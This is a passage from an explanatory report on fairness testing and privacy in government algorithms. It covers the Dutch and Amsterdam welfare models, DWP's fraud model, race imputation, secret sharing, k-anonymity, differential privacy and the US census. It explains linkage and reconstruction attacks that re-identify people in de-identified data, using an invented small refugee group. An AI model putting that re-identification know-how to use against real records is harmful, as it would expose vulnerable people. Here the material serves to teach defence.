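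More data about foreign parents would not have solved this, because the model would have treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk even if the nationality field had been correct for every applicant. The model was also only part of the cause. Under strict repayment rules, a family could lose its whole benefit over a small error on a form, whether software or an official had chosen the case.

Rotterdam's welfare fraud model relied partly on language, which can act as a proxy for nationality even when nationality is not an input. The city had used the model since 2018, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025). The model had more than 300 inputs. Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the training data, model and code, lists mental health history, relationships and languages among the things the model scored. The language inputs included how well people spoke and understood Dutch.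 Rotterdam paused the model in 2021. The city later told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

People with weaker Dutch may make more mistakes on complicated forms. If so, the model detected a real pattern, and better data would have made it clearer. But if someone makes a mistake because they can't read the form, it would make more sense to help them with it than to investigate them for fraud.

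The invented agency needs to know that someone speaks Tigrinya so it can book an interpreter. In Rotterdam, information about language could help put a person under investigation. The language data may be equally accurate in both places, so checking its quality would not reveal the difference in how it is used.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these problems and tried hard to avoid them. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to select welfare applications for investigation, with fewer investigations and less bias than the existing process. The city tested for bias and used a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It also consulted an advisory council that included welfare recipients, and the council's members objected to the plan. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave Lighthouse Reports the code and ran the journalists' tests on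 the real data.

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about an applicant, none of them gender, nationality or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, call the person to a meeting or visit their home. The city trained the model on past investigations and admitted that the label, "investigation worthy", was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, although staff normally flagged only about 7 per cent of the people on benefits.

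Whether the first version was fair depended on how one measured it:

| What the measure counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

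Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last one. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly.

The city's measure counts wrongly flagged applicants as a share of their whole group, so it depends on both the model's error rate among people who did not warrant investigation and the share of the group they make up. In these figures, such people made up about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 14 per cent of each group, the city's measure would find no bias. But among applicants who did not warrant investigation, the model would flag about 35 per cent of those who were non-Dutch and 26 per cent of those who were Dutch.

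Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias on one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another. A more accurate model can improve several measures at once. But when the underlying rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot make all of these measures equal. Here the underlying rates came from caseworkers' subjective labels, so the difference between the groups may have been partly an error.

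The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data. Before the change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities, and afterwards the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags.

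The correction widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the last measure in the table. It also increased the disadvantage for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. Still, the City of Amsterdam said in the Dutch algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the current process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

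From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men. Using the model mostly led to more investigations, while the chance that an investigation found a problem barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the pilot. It had found the system "still not fair and effective", in the words of an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website.

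The city had trained the model on data where more than half of the cases warranted investigation, so the model flagged too many people when such cases were much rarer. A higher threshold could have reduced this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The mix of applicants may have changed, or investigators may have applied the label differently. Some of the reversal may be chance, since three months may have produced few wrongful flags in each group. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results for Lighthouse Reports, which is another reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

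### Whether better data would have been enough

Amsterdam's pilot may have failed because its data were still inadequate. The city could have drawn a random sample of applications, asked two experienced workers to judge each one separately, and set the threshold based on the real rate of problems. One failed pilot with such unusual training data is not enough to conclude that a fair model was impossible.

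But collecting better data would have taken a lot of work and burdened applicants. If 7 per cent of applications warranted investigation, the city would need to examine about 7,100 random applications to find 500 such cases, and around 6,600 of those applicants would have done nothing to warrant it. A gentler method may be possible, since in an earlier test experts rechecked applications the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. But a check without bank statements or home visits might miss some problems.

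The other reading is that the city should not have automated this task at all. Better data could not settle which kind of error to equalise, or how much intrusion is acceptable for people who depend on welfare. Members of the advisory council objected to the plan itself, and a more accurate model would not necessarily have resolved their objections.

The weakness of this second reading is that the city's caseworkers were biased too. Before the model, they were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and shelving Smart Check did not change that. Choosing applications at random would treat groups equally in the sense that everyone would have the same chance of a check. But if only 7 per cent warranted investigation, 93 per cent of the checks would find nothing.

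The first reading seems right about why the model flagged too many people, but the second seems stronger on whether Amsterdam should have carried on. The pilot had shown almost no improvement in finding real problems, and a new attempt would have subjected welfare applicants to more scrutiny with no assurance that they would benefit.

An agency deciding whether to collect more data could ask what would happen if its data were perfect. At the UK border, perfect age estimates would protect children, although a face may not contain enough information to produce them. But perfect predictions of health spending would still have put sick Black patients behind equally sick white patients, and perfect nationality records would still have helped the Dutch tax authority discriminate.

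Better data are more likely to benefit the people they describe when a tool suggests English classes or housing help, provided that the label measures what those people need. The agency would still have to check whether the tool works equally well for them once it is in use. Amsterdam noticed that its correction had gone wrong only because it could compare results by nationality and gender, and many agencies lack the information to do the same.

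## Why checking for discrimination needs sensitive data

Many agencies cannot compare a tool's results by group as Amsterdam did, often because privacy rules discourage them from asking people which groups they belong to. A tool can make far more mistakes for one group than another even when its overall error rate looks fine. Detecting this requires measuring errors separately for each group (disaggregated evaluation), so the evaluator needs to know who belongs to which group. A ban on collecting protected attributes, the characteristics such as ethnicity or disability on which the law forbids discrimination, can therefore hide discrimination.

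Each step is roughly right, but each has exceptions that affect how much an agency needs to collect.

### Looking for unfairness without groups

Some discrimination is visible without any data on groups. Anyone who read the list of inputs to the Dutch tax authority's risk model could see that it used nationality.

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviews fairness methods that don't require knowing anyone's group. One approach is to make a model treat similar people similarly, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. The American hospital software that predicted health costs could have passed such a test if "similar" meant having similar costs. Another approach is to find the cases where a model does worst and improve it there. Wang and colleagues warn that these may just be cases the model misclassified, rather than members of a disadvantaged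 community. Either approach might improve a referral tool for Tigrinya speakers, but the agency could not tell whether it had without knowing who speaks Tigrinya.

A British example shows why checking a model's inputs is not enough. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to assess the fraud risk of requests for advances, early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit benefit. It provided 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, according to the fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. IMA (2026), the body that monitors EU citizens' rights in the UK, looked at classified information about the model and was satisfied that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in it. Yet the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, according to a passage of DWP's assessment quoted in Civil Service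 World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

Both findings can be true, because other inputs can be linked to nationality. A higher referral rate does not prove that the model makes more mistakes about non-UK nationals, since the underlying rate of fraud could differ between the groups. But nobody would have known to investigate this without comparing referral rates by nationality.

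DWP's tests also had gaps. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it covered, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. But Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* says that DWP used nationality as a proxy for ethnicity, relationship status for marital status and reported illness for disability. This suggests that DWP could not test ethnicity, marital status or disability directly. A comparison by nationality would miss unfair treatment of Black British claimants because it counts them together with white British claimants.

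An agency that finds a disparity is also not obliged to act on it. DWP weighed the statistics alongside the amount of fraud, the safeguards and the effect on claimants when deciding whether to keep using the model.

### What US agencies could not measure

For about fifty years, the United States has limited the personal information federal agencies may collect. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to collect only what they need and restricts them from sharing it with each other. Under the later Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency usually needs central approval and public comment before adding a question to a form.

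In January 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to check whether their programmes served racial and other groups equally. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied how the agencies responded. Of the 25 agencies whose plans were available, 21 named missing demographic data as a challenge. The paper also examined ten agencies that handle large numbers of claims, none of which systematically collected demographic data linked to how their programmes performed.

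Some agencies had data from the wrong stage for detecting discrimination. For certain disaster grants, the housing department required demographic information only about the people its grantees had served, so nobody could use it to check whether the process had unfairly turned others away.

The law blocked data collection for some or all programmes at four of the ten agencies, but old computer systems, a lack of money and fear of what the data might reveal also got in the way. The plans are the agencies' own accounts, and missing data is a convenient excuse for not having done an assessment. Thirteen of the 25 plans offered at most a partial or generic description of how the agency would fix the problem. The study is good evidence that limits on data can stop agencies from finding discrimination, but it doesn't show how much discrimination they missed.

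On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind these plans and, in a second order, told agencies to end their equity action plans as far as the law allowed. Duties set by Congress in law do not depend on Biden's order. For example, the 2008 Farm Bill requires the agriculture department to report demographic data on applicants for certain farm loans.

### Six ways to find out who belongs to a group

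Gupta and colleagues compare six methods that agencies have used to obtain data on race and ethnicity:

| Method | How it works | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record linkage | Match the agency's records with another body's | No new questions, wide coverage | Privacy laws may forbid it, and some matches will be wrong |
| Voluntary questions | Ask on the application form, with the option not to answer | People describe themselves and can refuse | Those who answer may differ from those who do not |
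| Mandatory questions | Require an answer on the form | Data on every applicant | Some people may not apply |
| Imputation | Estimate the attribute from details such as name and address | Cheap, covers nearly everyone | Biased estimates that are hard to check |
| Sample survey | Ask a random selection of people separately | Fewer people have to answer, and categories can be flexible | Expensive, and small groups need oversampling |
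| Visual observation | An official judges by looking | No need for the person to answer | Unreliable, and works only in person |

Visual observation is clearly the worst method, but agencies kept using it. The agriculture department banned it in 2011, yet its computer system still required staff to enter a value for race as late as 2019. Fewer than a third of the recipients in a $25 billion programme for farmers reported their own race, and employees guessed for most of the others, so the race data was complete but poor.

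Mandatory questions avoid gaps in the answers, but the people they frighten away are missing from the data altogether. This matters a lot for newcomers. In 2018 the US Census Bureau found that a proposed census question about citizenship would be a major barrier to taking part. But questions about sexual orientation and gender identity did not significantly reduce responses in the bureau's research, so it seems unwise to assume that every sensitive question has the same effect.

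The researchers think linking existing records has the fewest methodological problems. IRCC's linked records already allow this for country of birth and mother tongue, but not for race.

The invented agency already records who speaks Tigrinya, so it can test its referral tool by language without asking clients anything new. For disability or ethnic origin, a voluntary question would probably work best. A survey of a random tenth of its clients would reach only about six Tigrinya speakers.

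### Estimating race from a name and an address

The most common form of imputation in the United States combines a person's surname with where they live. It uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is a racial group, s is the surname and g is the place. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's members who live in that place. The denominator adds up the same product for every group, so that the probabilities total 100 per cent.

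In an invented example with only two groups, 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 40 per cent are white. One person with that surname lives in an area that is home to 0.1 per cent of the country's Black residents and 0.02 per cent of its white residents. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for Black and 0.4 × 0.0002 = 0.00008 for white. The probability that the person is Black is 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.00008), or about 88 per cent.

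Instead of labelling this person as Black, an analyst can count each mistake the tool makes about them as 88 per cent of a mistake for one group and 12 per cent for the other. However, this method can badly understate a disparity.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 clients each have a 70 per cent chance of being in group A, based on their names and addresses, and another 1,000 each have a 30 per cent chance. Everyone else is in group B, and the probabilities are correct. The tool is wrong for 20 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B, so it makes 170 mistakes among the first 1,000 clients and 130 among the second. Weighting these mistakes by the probabilities gives estimated error rates of 15.8 per cent for group A and 14.2 per cent for group B, a gap of 1.6 points instead of the true 10. The analyst could correct for this only by assuming that names and addresses are unrelated to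 the tool's mistakes except through group membership.

The method is likely to be weaker still for recent immigrants, for several reasons:

- The standard American version uses tables from the 2010 census, which cannot reflect people who arrived later. A rare surname may not be in the tables at all.
- Eritreans usually use their father's first name where a form asks for a surname. Names such as Daniel or Solomon reveal little about where someone comes from.
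- The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and place are unrelated. Newcomers from one country often settle near each other, which breaks this assumption.
- The tables have six broad categories. Even a perfect estimate would put an Eritrean refugee in the same group as a Black family that has lived in the United States for centuries.

Imputation can therefore help to detect large disparities between large groups, but it would tell the invented agency almost nothing about its Tigrinya speakers.

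Another approach is to calculate the range of disparities consistent with the available data. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) combined an organisation's records, which lacked the protected attribute, with separate census-style data that included it. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range always contained the true disparity. However, they tested the method only on three yes-or-no variables, and the computing needed grows exponentially as variables are added.

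Small groups pose a more basic problem, because a tool's overall error rate barely limits what theirs could be. If a tool is wrong for 10 per cent of clients and a group makes up half of all clients, the group's error rate must be between 0 and 20 per cent. If the group makes up only 0.5 per cent of clients, like the Tigrinya speakers, its error rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Details that appear in both datasets might narrow that range, but probably not by enough.

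### Measuring a disparity without seeing individual answers

An auditor needs totals for each group, such as the number of Tigrinya speakers and the number of mistakes the tool made about them. The auditor can get these totals without seeing a list of who speaks Tigrinya.

LinkedIn has built a system that does something like this for race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how a testing team handles the information about race, while a product team holds the results of the tool being tested.

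1. The testing team estimates racial probabilities from surnames and locations. It adds answers from the roughly 6 per cent of US members who have reported their race, after randomly changing about one answer in 19 (a form of differential privacy, which limits what the results can reveal about one person).
2. Each team encrypts its own member numbers and then the other team's encrypted numbers. The order of encryption makes no difference, so a member ends up with the same scrambled number in both tables. The testing team can match the rows without seeing whose they are.
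3. The product team encrypts its results in a way that lets the testing team multiply them by the racial probabilities and add them up without reading them.
4. The product team decrypts only the final figures for each group, and the system deletes the records about individual members.

Neither team ever sees a member's identity, estimated race and results together. LinkedIn found no statistically significant disparity in the two ranking systems it tested, but this is rather weak evidence that they were fair. Uncertain estimates of race make the measured gaps between groups smaller, and LinkedIn's margins of error don't account for that uncertainty. LinkedIn also reports a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, but intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

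The system shows that private measurement can work at a large scale, but a small agency would find it hard to copy. Osoba and colleagues report that testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system run by one party. LinkedIn also sets a minimum group size, and a group of 60 people is still a small sample when its data is encrypted.

If people are willing to state their group, a simpler method is secret sharing. It is a form of secure multi-party computation, in which several organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a computer takes a person's answer, x, and a random number, r, then sends x + r to one organisation and x − r to another. Neither number alone reveals the answer,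 but their average is x.

Take three clients and record a Tigrinya speaker as 1 and anyone else as 0:

| Client | Answer | Random number | Agency's share | Auditor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 38 | −36 |
| Second | 0 | −12 | −12 | 12 |
| Third | 1 | 205 | 206 | −204 |
| Total | 2 | | 232 | −228 |

The average of the two totals is 2, so there are two Tigrinya speakers. Suppose the tool was wrong for the first and second clients. The two organisations then add up only those clients' shares and get 26 and −24. The average is 1, so the tool was wrong for one of the two Tigrinya speakers. Neither organisation has learned which clients speak Tigrinya.

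A trusted third party receives the original answer and splits it, so people have to rely on that organisation to delete the answer and the random number. Splitting the answer on the client's own phone would avoid this. The totals can also reveal someone's answer if the group is small enough.

To study whether people would contribute their data, He and colleagues recruited 833 job seekers in Europe and analysed the responses of 795. Participants chose between different designs for checking hiring software and rated each feature on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. Anonymisation and encryption scored 76, and adding storage split between organisations raised the score to 86. Research centres scored 77 as a place to store the data, compared with 57 for specialised companies.

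Participants put privacy protection first when they ranked the features directly, but payment had the most influence when they chose between complete designs. Sharing data for no payment scored only 40. Non-white participants were more accepting of basic anonymisation and encryption than white participants, at 80 compared with 74.

These results are encouraging, but a score of 86 does not mean that 86 per cent of people would hand over their data. The choices were hypothetical, and the participants came from a paid online panel. About three-quarters had a university education. Compared with them, a refugee who needs help with housing may feel much less free to refuse or be much more afraid to agree.

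### What EU law allows

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally dealt with this problem by allowing providers (roughly, developers) of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin, health and religion, and the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, normally restricts their use.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this permission through a new Article 4a to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation's introduction gives the example of biased tools that assess applications for public permits. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

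Under this permission, an organisation may use the data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. It must limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the safeguards include pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), access controls and limits on sharing.

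The amendment does not require anyone to look for bias, as Orrick also points out. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for it, but that duty will not apply to many of these systems until December 2027. An agency that does not want to find a disparity can therefore decline to use the new permission.

The deletion rule may also make it harder to recheck a model after it has been corrected. If Amsterdam had deleted its sensitive data after correcting the first version of its model, it would have had to obtain such data again to notice that the bias had reversed. This is a drawback of the rule more than a mistake in it, because deletion protects people from later misuse of their data.

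### Whether the data would make targeting easier

Many people object that a list made to detect discrimination can also be used to discriminate. Rotterdam's fraud model scored people's language skills, and a government could use an ethnicity field to find members of a minority. The people this could harm most are often those the test is supposed to protect.

Gupta and colleagues reply that agencies can hold the data separately. The office that measures disparities would see the data, while the staff who decide claims or investigate fraud would not. In the US Treasury, for example, tax analysts could use census data on race without sharing them with the units that choose whom to audit. The researchers cite an older American principle that nobody should use an identifiable record collected for statistics to make a decision about the person it describes.

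This protects well against everyday misuse. A caseworker can't hold a client's ethnicity against her if it doesn't appear on the screen, and a developer can't train a fraud model on a field that the fraud team never receives. It gives less protection against a government that changes the rules, as US agencies showed when they passed tax and health records to immigration authorities. Secret sharing is safer because someone would have to obtain both halves of the data, but a government with power over both organisations could still order them to combine the halves.

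Refusing to collect data does not remove the danger either. Many files already contain names, addresses and countries of birth, and a rough guess at someone's group from their surname may be enough to harass them, even when it is too inaccurate for a fairness test. The risk a test adds depends on what data the agency already holds. Testing by language adds little risk at the invented agency, which needs to know its clients' languages anyway. Recording religion or sexual orientation just to test a referral tool would create a new danger, and the groups are so small that the test might not detect a problem.

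Even if the data were kept in a separate office, the staff of that office could still identify the six Tigrinya speakers in the small town. A record without a name may be enough to identify someone if it gives their town, age and language.

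## Anonymising records when the group is small

De-identification means removing or altering identifying details in records, whatever risk of identification remains. Deleting names is one form of it, and another is pseudonymisation, which replaces direct identifiers (fields that point to one person, such as a name or client number) with codes that someone can still link back to the person. Anonymisation is much harder, because afterwards no one should reasonably be able to identify the people in the data.

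Some codes can also be traced back to client numbers. Suppose the invented agency puts each client number through a hash function, a public formula that turns it into scrambled characters. Nobody can run the formula backwards, but if client numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million possibilities, and a laptop can hash them all to find the match. Random codes are safer, but the data are still only pseudonymised as long as the agency keeps a list connecting the codes to clients.

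### How a linkage attack works

A linkage attack matches a dataset without names to one that has them. It uses quasi-identifiers, which are fields such as town, age or language that do not identify a person on their own but can when combined.

Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, carried out a famous re-identification in the 1990s. A Massachusetts agency had given researchers the hospital records of state employees without their names, but with their birth date, sex and postal code. Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list for Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived. The list had the same three fields, along with names. Six people on it had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postal code. Sweeney could then pick out the governor's hospital record.

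The voter list left out residents who had not registered, so another man with the same details could in principle have been the patient. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization"* (2015) points out more generally that an attacker who finds a unique record still needs a named source to match it to. In one dataset it examines, almost 75 per cent of patients were unique on three sets of features, but that alone does not reveal who they were.

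*Health Data in an Open World* (2017) replies that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can identify someone if he knows the facts that make her unique and knows she is in the data. This reply seems stronger for the six Tigrinya speakers in the small town, whose neighbours may know roughly how old they are, what language they speak and which agency helps them. A neighbour's memory can then serve as the "named source".

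### How quickly people become unique

Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that 87 per cent of Americans had a unique combination of birth date, sex and five-digit postal code. Philippe Golle repeated the exercise in 2006 and got about 63 per cent. In 2019 Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye used a statistical model to estimate that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98 per cent of Americans in any dataset.

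The agency's 12,000 clients show why the share rises so fast. Suppose they are spread evenly over two sexes, 60 birth years, ten languages, 20 towns and five levels of education:

| Fields the attacker knows | Possible combinations | Clients per combination | Share of clients who are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and birth year | 120 | 100 | practically none |
| Language as well | 1,200 | 10 | practically none |
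| Town as well | 24,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Education as well | 120,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

Each field looks harmless, and the first two rows suggest there is plenty of room. Then one more field makes most people unique.

Real clients are not spread evenly, and it takes far fewer details to single someone out in a small group. If someone already knows that a client is one of the six Tigrinya speakers in the town, sex and birth year would single that client out about 96 per cent of the time. In American census blocks with one to nine residents, over 95 per cent of people share their combination of sex and age in years with no one else in the block, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022).

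### k-anonymity on six records

A dataset is k-anonymous if it has no direct identifiers and each record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. The agency chooses k. Here are the six records, with invented details:

| Town | Language | Sex | Age | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small town | Tigrinya | Woman | 24 | Facing eviction |
| Small town | Tigrinya | Woman | 31 | Facing eviction |
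| Small town | Tigrinya | Woman | 38 | Facing eviction |
| Small town | Tigrinya | Man | 27 | Facing eviction |
| Small town | Tigrinya | Man | 35 | Facing eviction |
| Small town | Tigrinya | Man | 52 | Facing eviction |

The agency first decides which fields an outsider might know. If these are only town and language, all six records look the same and form one group, which satisfies k-anonymity at k = 5 but not at k = 10.

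Adding sex splits the six records into two groups of three, which also fails at k = 5. Adding exact age makes every record unique. Wider age bands don't solve the problem. If the agency uses "under 40" and "40 or over", the groups are three women under 40, two men under 40 and one man aged 40 or over.

At k = 10 the agency has to merge the six records with others or suppress them (leave them out). It could replace the town with a region, but a referral tool could then no longer identify nearby services. Merging Tigrinya into "East African languages" would again hide how well the tool works in Tigrinya. Suppressing the records would remove only 0.05 per cent of the agency's clients, but 10 per cent of its Tigrinya speakers, including all of those in the small town.

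Readers may also be able to work out a suppressed number from the published ones. If the agency publishes a total of 200 clients in the town, and the counts for the languages it shows add up to 194, the hidden language must have six. To prevent this, the agency would have to hide the count for a second language, even if that group was large enough to publish.

There is no natural value for k. *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) gives the usual reasoning that the chance of picking the right record is one divided by the size of the group. That chance is 17 per cent for the six and at most 10 per cent at k = 10. An agency may accept a higher chance when sharing data with one developer under contract than when publishing it for anyone to download.

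### When the whole group shares the secret

The last column of the table shows a worse problem. Suppose the agency removes age and sex and settles for k = 5. An employer who knows that a worker in the town speaks Tigrinya cannot tell which of the six records is hers, but can tell that she is facing eviction because all six clients are.

A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires at least l different values of the sensitive field in every group. The six records fail even at l = 2 because they all say "facing eviction". If one said "secure housing" instead, they would pass, but the employer could still guess "facing eviction" and be right five times out of six. This risk is especially high for small groups because their members often share a landlord, a sponsor or a reason for leaving home.

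k-anonymity also protects only one release at a time. Suppose a woman's group in the agency's data contains the referrals "shelter", "English class" and "childcare". A second organisation publishes its own k-anonymous data, and her group there contains "shelter", "legal aid" and "job search". Someone who knows she used both organisations for the same problem can see that only "shelter" appears in both.

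### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a limit on how much any one person's data can change what an organisation publishes. It doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker already knows. In its original form, the requirement is

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one person, M is the procedure that produces the published result, and S is any set of possible results. The inequality must hold for every such pair, whichever dataset is called D. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a woman is in the data, the published result can raise that estimate to at most 73 per cent when ε is 1 and 52.5 per cent when ε is 0.1.

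The standard way to publish a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number x drawn with density

(ε / 2) × e^(−ε|x|)

Most draws are close to zero, and larger ones are increasingly rare. To see why this meets the requirement, suppose the true count is 6 if a certain woman is included and 5 if she is not. The distances from any published figure to 5 and to 6 differ by at most one, so the figure's density differs between the two cases by a factor of at most e^ε.

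The average size of the error is 1/ε, so it is 1 at epsilon 1 and 10 at epsilon 0.1. It doesn't depend on how many people the agency is counting:

| True count | Average error at epsilon 1 | Average error at epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (Tigrinya speakers in the town) | 17% of the count | 167% of the count |
| 60 (all Tigrinya speakers) | 1.7% | 17% |
| 12,000 (all clients) | 0.008% | 0.08% |

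At epsilon 0.1, the agency can publish a very accurate count of all its clients, but the count for the group of six would be negative about 27 per cent of the time.

The chance of picking the right person out of n matching records is 1/n, and the average relative error in a protected count of n people is 1/(εn). Both fall as the group grows. The six are so few that they are both easy to identify and hard to count accurately, and changing ε cannot solve this.

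A small sample can create more uncertainty than the noise does, though. Suppose the agency wants to publish how many mistakes its referral tool made about the 60 Tigrinya speakers. At epsilon 1, the noise moves the error rate by up to 5 percentage points in 95 per cent of cases, but testing the tool on only 60 people already gave a margin of error of about 8 points. At epsilon 0.1, the noise could move the rate by up to 50 points, which makes the result useless.

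The agency also has to divide its total epsilon among everything it publishes. If the total is 1 and it publishes ten counts that may all include the same person, it can give each count 0.1. Training a model works similarly. The developer limits how much each record can change the model and adds noise at every training step, so a pattern that occurs in only 60 records is among the first to disappear.

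A low epsilon can be misleading, as *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2026) explains. Its meaning depends on what counts as a unit of data. If an agency protects single service entries at epsilon 0.1, and each Tigrinya speaker has 20 entries, the guarantee for a whole person weakens to epsilon 2. An agency buying a "differentially private" product should ask whether the guarantee covers people or entries.

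### What happened in the US census

The US Census Bureau has tried most of these methods on small populations. By law it must keep people's answers confidential, but it also publishes figures for census blocks, of which there were about 11 million in 2010.

The US Census Bureau used swapping for the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses. It picked households that stood out in their neighbourhood and exchanged their details with those of similar households elsewhere. Most users treated the published figures as exact, and the bureau kept the details of the method secret.

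For 2020 it switched to an algorithm called TopDown, which adds differentially private noise to the counts. A second step then adjusts the noisy counts so that none is negative and those for small areas add up to those for larger ones. These adjustments can introduce errors. If the invented agency used Laplace noise at epsilon 0.1 and replaced every negative count with zero, it would on average report the six as 8.7 and report five Tigrinya speakers in a town that had none.

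Many users feared that the new system would ruin the data for small places. In *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023) made the first independent comparison of both methods' results with the confidential data. They could not see those data, but the bureau had released the noisy counts from a run of TopDown on the 2010 census. Because the noise averages zero, they could use these counts to estimate the errors in the finished figures.

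They found that both methods were nearly unbiased on average and had errors of similar size, though errors were substantially larger for Hispanic and multiracial people. The errors were usually no greater than other census errors, such as missing people, but they could be large relative to the population in places with few residents. These are averages over thousands of areas, so they could hide serious errors in particular towns.

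Indigenous communities had particular reason to worry, since many tribal areas have few residents and don't follow county boundaries. TopDown might have had to calculate the total for such an area by adding up many small pieces, each with its own noise. The bureau therefore handled American Indian and Alaska Native areas separately within each state to make their figures more accurate. The talk *Federal Data and Tribal Data about Native People and Tribal Lands* (Liebler, 2024) still listed the "differential privacy debacle" among the troubles with the 2020 census, though this is a sociologist's judgement and not a measurement. The bureau's own follow-up survey estimated that the census missed 5.6 per cent of Native people living on reservations, so noise was not the only problem with their figures.

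### The bureau's reply

The bureau's defence was that the older method also distorted small counts, and that it leaked. There is good evidence for both.

In *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census*, Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the Census Bureau's swapping method from public documents, court papers and conversations with census staff. Like TopDown, their version caused large errors in rural areas. It also biased some statistics used in voting rights cases, but in the opposite direction from differential privacy. The researchers had to guess details such as the share of households swapped, and their starting data had already been through the bureau's swapping once, so their results are only a reasonable approximation of what happened in 2010.

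The leak came from the large number of tables. Someone with enough summaries can often reconstruct the individual records. If the invented agency published that the town's three Tigrinya-speaking women had an average age of 31, with the youngest 24 and the oldest 38, anyone could work out that the third was 31.

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), US Census Bureau researchers used the bureau's own published tables to rebuild individual records of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They could confirm that every record was right in 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people. Within those blocks, they could infer with 95 per cent accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from their neighbours. Swapping was meant to protect these people, but its design did not account for how many of them there were.

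The attack was a simulation by people who could check their answers, and it targeted race and ethnicity, which may seem only mildly sensitive. The same technique would be far more dangerous if used on an agency's records of immigration status or domestic violence.

Comparing the two methods by their epsilons can be misleading, because publishing more exact statistics makes epsilon look better. The definition treats those statistics as already known. Bailie and colleagues calculate that a form of swapping similar to the 2010 method, with 5 per cent of records swapped, has an epsilon between about 12 and 19, and the lower values come from versions that leave more of the statistics unchanged.

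### Where the dispute stands in 2026

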